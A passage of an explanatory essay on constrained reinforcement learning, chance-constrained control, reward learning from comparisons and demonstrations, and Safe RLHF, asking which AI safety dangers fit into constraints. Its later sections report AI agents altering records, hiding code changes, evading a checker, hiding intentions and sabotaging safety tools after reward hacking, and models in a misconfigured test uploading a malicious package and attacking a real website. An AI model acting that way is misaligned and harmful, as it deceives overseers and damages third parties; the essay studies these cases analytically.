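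Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, had already observed this behaviour in simulations where the task was only to stay in the safe set. In one, a vehicle moving at constant speed tries to stay near the centre of an area while avoiding a forbidden zone with 90% probability. Under the optimal policy, a vehicle that has entered the zone continues through it. They conclude that such policies may be "controversial" for many applications. The formulation suits tasks that restart from the same state many times and where a constraint no longer matters once it has been violated.

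One remedy is to include the harm in the objective. In the six-state example, suppose the objective subtracts *c* units of reward for the harm of entering *s*₅. Action *a*₁ then earns 1 − *c*. The optimal policy picks *a*₀ on both routes if *c* is greater than 1, but is the same as before if *c* is less than 1. So this remedy works only if the designer can quantify the harm and sets *c* high enough.

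The choice of what to penalize also matters. Schmid and colleagues compared their method with an older one that adds a penalty for every step in the unsafe set. In the vehicle simulation, the older method made the vehicle leave the forbidden zone as fast as possible, with the same 90% safety and a somewhat higher average cost (7,580 compared with 7,260). In a second simulation, the goal was to catch as many fish as possible while keeping the stock above a critical level for 100 steps with 75% probability. The older method's policy protected the stock until near the end and then fished it to collapse, because only a few steps remained to be penalized. A penalty on the fish missing at the end would have measured the damage better.

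Another remedy is to add a second constraint. In the six-state example, if the designer also required that at most 20% of all runs end in *s*₅, the reward would fall to 0.2, and the policy would have to pick *a*₀ in at least 60% of the runs that had already failed. The memoryless policy would then do as well as any other. A CMDP can include such a limit as one more expected total, although Ni and Kamgarpour prove their reach-avoid theorem for a single constraint.

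Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge the problem and suggest a third remedy, counting reward only in runs that meet the specification. In their example, no run would then earn any reward, so failing on purpose would no longer increase it. But the reward also wouldn't encourage good behavior after a failure, because a failed run would earn nothing whatever the policy did. They leave open whether adding something to the state would again make memoryless policies sufficient.

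### Newer results from other groups

John Lygeros, a co-author of the 2014 paper, has since studied a closely related problem with Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026). In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, they minimise a cost but ignore the cost of unsafe runs. They prove that the problem becomes a CMDP if the state also includes the total cost so far. The policy needs that total because a run's earlier costs count only if the run ends safely.

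If failed runs add nothing to the total cost, a policy can lower that total by failing whenever a run's cost gets high. Schmid and colleagues remove any advantage from failing on purpose by letting the optimiser leave some safe runs out of the total too, as long as the runs it counts still make up the required probability.

Schmid and colleagues illustrate the effect with a delivery robot that has to reach its target with 60% probability while using little energy. Under the standard formulation, the robot sometimes gives up at once to save energy and otherwise takes a long, safe route. Under the new formulation, it no longer gives up, and the average energy used in successful deliveries falls from 21.8 to 19.7 over 1,000 simulated runs, though failed runs may use a lot of energy. They recommend the change for irreversible harm such as a plane crash, where the fuel saved is irrelevant. For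 a building that gets a few degrees too warm, trading comfort against cost can be reasonable. Their main method needs a known model.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, do learn without one. Their algorithm, RAPCPO, learns a function that gives a lower bound on the probability of success, which is the useful kind of bound for safety. Because the bound is discounted, it becomes very loose for long tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always arrives after exactly 200 steps would get a bound of only about 13%. RAPCPO corrects for this by dividing by a learned estimate of the discounting, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

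In simulations with random noise in the robots' actions, RAPCPO reached the target in about 94% of runs with a hopping robot and 80% with a running one. Unlike Ni and Kamgarpour's method, which explores safely but lacks such experiments, RAPCPO does not keep every policy feasible during learning. RAPCPO's convergence theorem also concerns a substitute objective.

Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems*, study a different shortcoming of simple policies. They maximise the probability of arrival, with no deadline, while limiting the probability of ever entering danger. They prove that the best stationary policy, which uses the same action probabilities at every visit to a state, can have a probability of arrival below that of the best policy overall by a margin arbitrarily close to 1.

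Their example has a target, a danger state and a starting state where the system can wait or try. Each try has a 10% chance of moving the system to the target or the danger state, and otherwise it stays where it is. Suppose that one in ten of those moves ends in danger, and that the limit on the risk of danger is 9%. A stationary policy that tries at all, however rarely, will eventually leave the starting state and has a 10% risk of danger. That exceeds the limit, so the only feasible stationary policy is to wait for ever, which never reaches the target. A policy that chooses once at random, with a 90% chance of always trying and a 10% chance of always waiting, has a risk of exactly 9% and reaches the target 81% of the time.

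The difference was smaller in their more realistic test, in which a ship crosses a windy river to a port and can anchor permanently in shallow water on the way. Policies with one random switch raised the probability of arrival by up to 16%, from 0.138 to 0.160. The required level of safety had a much larger effect. When the ship had to stay out of danger with 65% probability, it reached the port 67% of the time. At 85% it arrived 40% of the time, and at 95% only 8%, because it anchored permanently in 87% of runs.

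## Learning what people want, and the wider concerns of AI safety

In the fishery simulation, the policy that fished the stock to collapse was optimal for the penalty its designers had written. Every guarantee described so far is relative to the reward and constraints that somebody wrote down, and it still holds when those are wrong. A written reward or constraint that fails to capture what people want is called a *misspecified objective*. Kamgarpour's group has approached this problem by learning the reward from people, who can often tell which of two drives was better without having a formula for good driving.

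### Learning a reward from comparisons

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) warn early in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a misspecified reward can lead to "suboptimal or unsafe behavior". Their source is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues that also lists safe exploration as an open problem. Kamgarpour and her coauthors study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a person compares two trajectories, or records of what the system did, and picks the better one. Developers also use RLHF to train chatbots.

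They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as progress and hard braking. Let φ(τ) be the discounted total of each feature along a trajectory τ, and *w* the unknown weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers τ to τ′ is

σ(*w* · (φ(τ) − φ(τ′))), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

For example, suppose a unit of progress adds 1 point to a drive's score and a unit of hard braking subtracts 2. If one drive makes 3 more units of progress than another but has 1 more unit of hard braking, it scores 1 point more, and a person prefers it 73% of the time. With a 5-point lead, a person prefers it 99.3% of the time.

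The basic algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the weights from all the answers so far, using logistic regression.
2. Draw random weights around the estimate, with the widest spread where the answers have revealed least.
3. Use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to find a near-optimal policy for the drawn weights.
4. Run this policy and the previous one, and ask which trajectory is better.

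The random draw makes the learner try policies it would otherwise ignore. Many earlier methods instead search for the policy with the largest bonus for uncertainty, which is computationally intractable in general.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total regret after *T* rounds is at most on the order of √(κ*d*³*T*), ignoring logarithms, where *d* is the number of features. The average regret per round therefore shrinks like 1/√*T*. A variant that only explores returns a policy within ε of the best after about κ*d*³/ε² rounds.

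The factor κ accounts for how little can be learned from a person's answer when one trajectory is far better than the other. It is about 150 if scores can differ by at most 5 points. But if each step's reward can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, scores can differ by up to 20 points, and κ is about 485 million. An engineer can't use this bound to plan how many questions to ask, and the sample bounds for safe exploration have the same limitation.

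A person also can't answer questions after every round. A refined version, LRPO-OD, collects pairs of trajectories in batches and has people answer questions only about the pairs that most reduce the range of plausible weights. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of *T*, and several people can answer the questions in a batch at the same time.

The experiments use a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. RPO needed at most 150 answers over 30 rounds of five comparisons each, while a conventional learner queried the true reward about 4.9 million times. All the versions performed about as well as the conventional learner, and LRPO-OD reached the highest performance with the fewest questions. RPO needs fewer answers, but the learner still has to practise at length in the simulator for each new set of weights.

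The simulator's own reward, rather than people, generated the answers, and it was a weighted sum of features the learner already had. Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge. The list of features can also be wrong. If it leaves out the distance to cyclists, no number of comparisons can produce a reward that directly penalises passing too close. Learning the weights removes one source of misspecification, but somebody still has to choose the features.

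### The learner explores without a safety constraint

The 2025 problem has no safety constraint. Each new policy is near-optimal for randomly drawn weights, and the algorithm does not check whether the policy is dangerous to run. This is clearest in the variant that only explores, which draws the weights from a distribution centred on zero, so any set of weights is as likely as its opposite. If the only feature were how upright the pole is, half of the draws would reward letting it fall. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues expected this variant to perform poorly during training, and they report that it did.

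In a simulator, this is harmless. On a real vehicle, the person would be comparing two drives that had already happened, one of which might have ended in a crash. The regret bound doesn't prevent such a crash, because it only limits the total regret over all rounds, and a few terrible rounds hardly change that total.

The obvious remedy is to combine the method with the log barrier, learning the reward from comparisons while keeping every trial policy feasible. That would require a strictly feasible first policy and a constraint signal the learner can measure from the start. The designer would therefore have to specify the constraint correctly before preference learning began.

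### What demonstrations can and cannot reveal

A system can also learn what people want from an expert's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal. This is appealing because the reward might carry over to a new car or city, where copying the old actions would fail.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study the case where the expert also respects safety constraints. Their example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2, and an expert who favours the better action without always choosing it. Without the constraint, this expert would pick the second action 88% of the time, but the constraint limits that to 75%.

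An observer who knows about the cap can conclude from the 75% only that the second action is worth at least 1.1 more than the first, because the expert would behave the same way whether the difference were 2 or 200. An observer who doesn't know about the cap would take the difference to be only 1.1. If someone later lifts the cap, a policy based on that figure will still choose the second action 75% of the time, whereas the expert would have moved to 88%.

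A second ambiguity arises even without constraints. Adding a reward for entering a state and subtracting an equivalent amount for leaving it (after discounting) doesn't change the best behaviour, so this change can't be inferred from demonstrations. In an environment with different dynamics, the two amounts may no longer cancel. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under their assumptions, a learned reward carries over to all nearby dynamics and all constraint limits only if it equals the true one up to a constant. Such a reward can be learned from demonstrations in one environment only if the designer suitably restricts the possible rewards, and there is a condition for checking whether a restriction is sufficient when the dynamics are known.

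Watching experts in two environments helps, but less reliably than earlier theory suggested. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two states, one of which the expert wants to be in. In the first environment, actions have no effect on where the system goes, and in the second they have almost none. The exact opposite of the true reward then fits both experts nearly perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a policy trained on this reversed reward steers away from the state the expert wanted.

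The standard test accepts any two environments that differ, however slightly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with a measure of how much they differ. They prove that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments can give a reward that works under any dynamics, while demonstrations from a single expert are enough only for small changes in the dynamics.

Two papers from 2026 reduce the amount of data needed. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that a standard measure of imitation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, whereas earlier bounds shrank only with the square root of that number. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred. The result holds even if no reward in the chosen class explains the expert's behavior, but it then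 guarantees only an error close to that of the best reward in the class, which may itself poorly describe what the expert wants.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), which Kamgarpour co-wrote, lets the learner choose where to ask for a demonstration. The learner first tries each available environment, then picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In tests with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial round learned as much from 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did from 100, although the paper's theorem doesn't cover that version. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In such mazes the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares are worth the same.

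Their theorem also identifies an error that no number of demonstrations in the available environments can remove. It arises when a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of those environments reveals.

### The same mathematics in chatbots

Kamgarpour's work most closely matches the training of large language models in its use of the constrained Markov decision process. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to compare a chatbot's answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. They trained one model to predict each, then maximised predicted helpfulness subject to a limit on predicted harm. After three rounds, human evaluators judged 2.45% of answers to their test prompts harmful, down from 53.08%.

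Dai and colleagues first required every possible answer to have a cost at or below zero. Because this is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the expected cost instead. A limit of zero would allow nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8, since their average is −0.1. Safety in expectation has the same weakness when applied to patients or cars. Safe RLHF is also a primal-dual method, so it may exceed the limit during training, which is tolerable when nobody outside the laboratory reads the text that violates it.

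*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical guarantee. Its algorithm, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts during training, then uses them to calculate an upper bound on the expected cost. It returns the model only if the bound is within the limit.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the cost averages −0.3 on 100 such prompts, with a standard deviation of 2. If δ is 10%, the upper bound is −0.3 + 1.29 × 0.2, or about −0.04. This is below the limit of zero, so the model passes. With 50 prompts and the same average and standard deviation, the bound would be about +0.07, and the algorithm would return no model.

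In 30 trials with δ at 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. Thirty is about the fewest trials that could support the claim that the failure rate is at most 10%, since a true rate of 9.5% would still produce no failures in 30 trials about one time in twenty.

The guarantee covers only the final model, whereas safe exploration covers every policy used during training. It also applies to the cost that the trained predictor assigns, which may differ from the harm an answer does. Results from Dai and colleagues give some idea of the difference. Their combined cost model agreed with annotators on which of two answers was more harmful in 70.44% of test pairs, and on whether an answer was safe in 85.83% of cases. A tighter statistical bound on the predicted cost would not reduce those errors.

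Later work changes other parts of the scheme. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method called RAD that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, which addresses the example of the ten answers more directly. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues against the separate labels because real preferences mix several objectives in unknown proportions.

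### Which dangers fit into a constraint

Much of AI safety is about dangers that are harder to express as constraints. A constraint needs a measurable quantity, a limit on it, and a distribution of situations over which the limit should hold.

A misspecified objective is wrong from the start, and detecting the error requires some other information about what people want. Comparisons and demonstrations provide this information, with the gaps described above.

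Deception can be partly measured. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes cases on its Alignment Science Blog such as an AI agent altering records or hiding a change to code. It argues that developers can use concrete cases like these to measure similar failures. A designer could then limit how often such failures occur.

However, the safe-exploration theorems assume that measurements of the constraint are correct apart from sampling error. Suppose an agent misreports its work in 5% of runs and a checker catches 80% of those cases, so the measured rate is 4%. If training lowers the measured rate to 1%, the constraint is satisfied whether the true rate has fallen to 1.25% or is still 5%, with the agent now evading the checker in four cases out of five.

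Deception can also begin with a misspecified reward. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, a November 2025 Anthropic paper on reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) describes an experimental model that began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools without being trained to.

With misuse, the main obstacle is that the prompts a model receives in use may differ from those it was tested on. A developer can measure how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker looks for prompts outside that set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the prompts in use resemble those in training, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. A limit that held for every possible prompt would deal with this, but Dai and colleagues had to relax that requirement. The harm may also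 depend on what the user does with an answer, which the developer never observes.

Some parts of human control are easy to express as constraints. For example, a chance constraint can require a robot to stop within one second of a command with probability 99.9%. A wider loss of control is much harder to express, because a CMDP treats the constraint signal and the rule for updating the policy as fixed, and a system that could influence its operators might change both. Researchers also can't estimate the probability of an irreversible event through repeated trials.

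### A simulation that was connected to the internet

Both the specification and the model of the environment mattered in cybersecurity tests at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

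One suitable constraint is that no traffic may leave the test network. It is easy to write, and engineers can measure compliance from network logs and enforce it with a filter that works regardless of the model's goals. The testers believed the network was isolated, but it wasn't, so a mathematically valid safety proof that assumed isolation would not have applied to the actual network.

A constraint on the model's own behaviour is harder to write. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reports a follow-up test in which an edited transcript gave Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that its targets were real. The model acknowledged that real harm had become more likely, but attacked anyway. So the false information about the network doesn't fully explain the behaviour. A constraint could require the model to stop whenever the probability that a target is real exceeds, say, one in a thousand.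 But the model would have to estimate that probability, and in a realistic simulation the evidence is designed to look real.

Anthropic calls the actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed evidence of what they had done. A network filter would probably have been enough here, but it would offer less protection against a system trying to get around it.

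### What a limited guarantee is worth

Control theorists can answer that a precise, limited guarantee is more useful than a broad aim with no proof behind it. The theorem's assumptions are stated, so engineers know what to check, including when something goes wrong. In the incident above, the assumption to check was a network connection. HC-RLHF's option of returning no model is also useful in practice, because a lack of evidence then leads to a decision not to deploy.

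Critics can reply that the theorem covers the easier part of the problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes guarantees for much more general AI systems. These guarantees would rest on a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. For a drone, the model is a list of forces and the specification is a map of places to avoid. For an agent that writes software and deals with people, the model would have to cover how people react and the specification would have to cover what counts as harming them, and the proof could be no better than the model and specification it relies on.

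The critics' point is stronger for general-purpose agents, and the results on demonstrations support it, since some errors in a learned reward provably remain however much data the learner collects. Proofs are still worth having where the dynamics and the harm are well understood, as they are for many of the machines in Kamgarpour's papers. Her joint papers on reward learning cite alignment research to motivate a technical problem, which is not evidence of her views on catastrophic risk or regulation.
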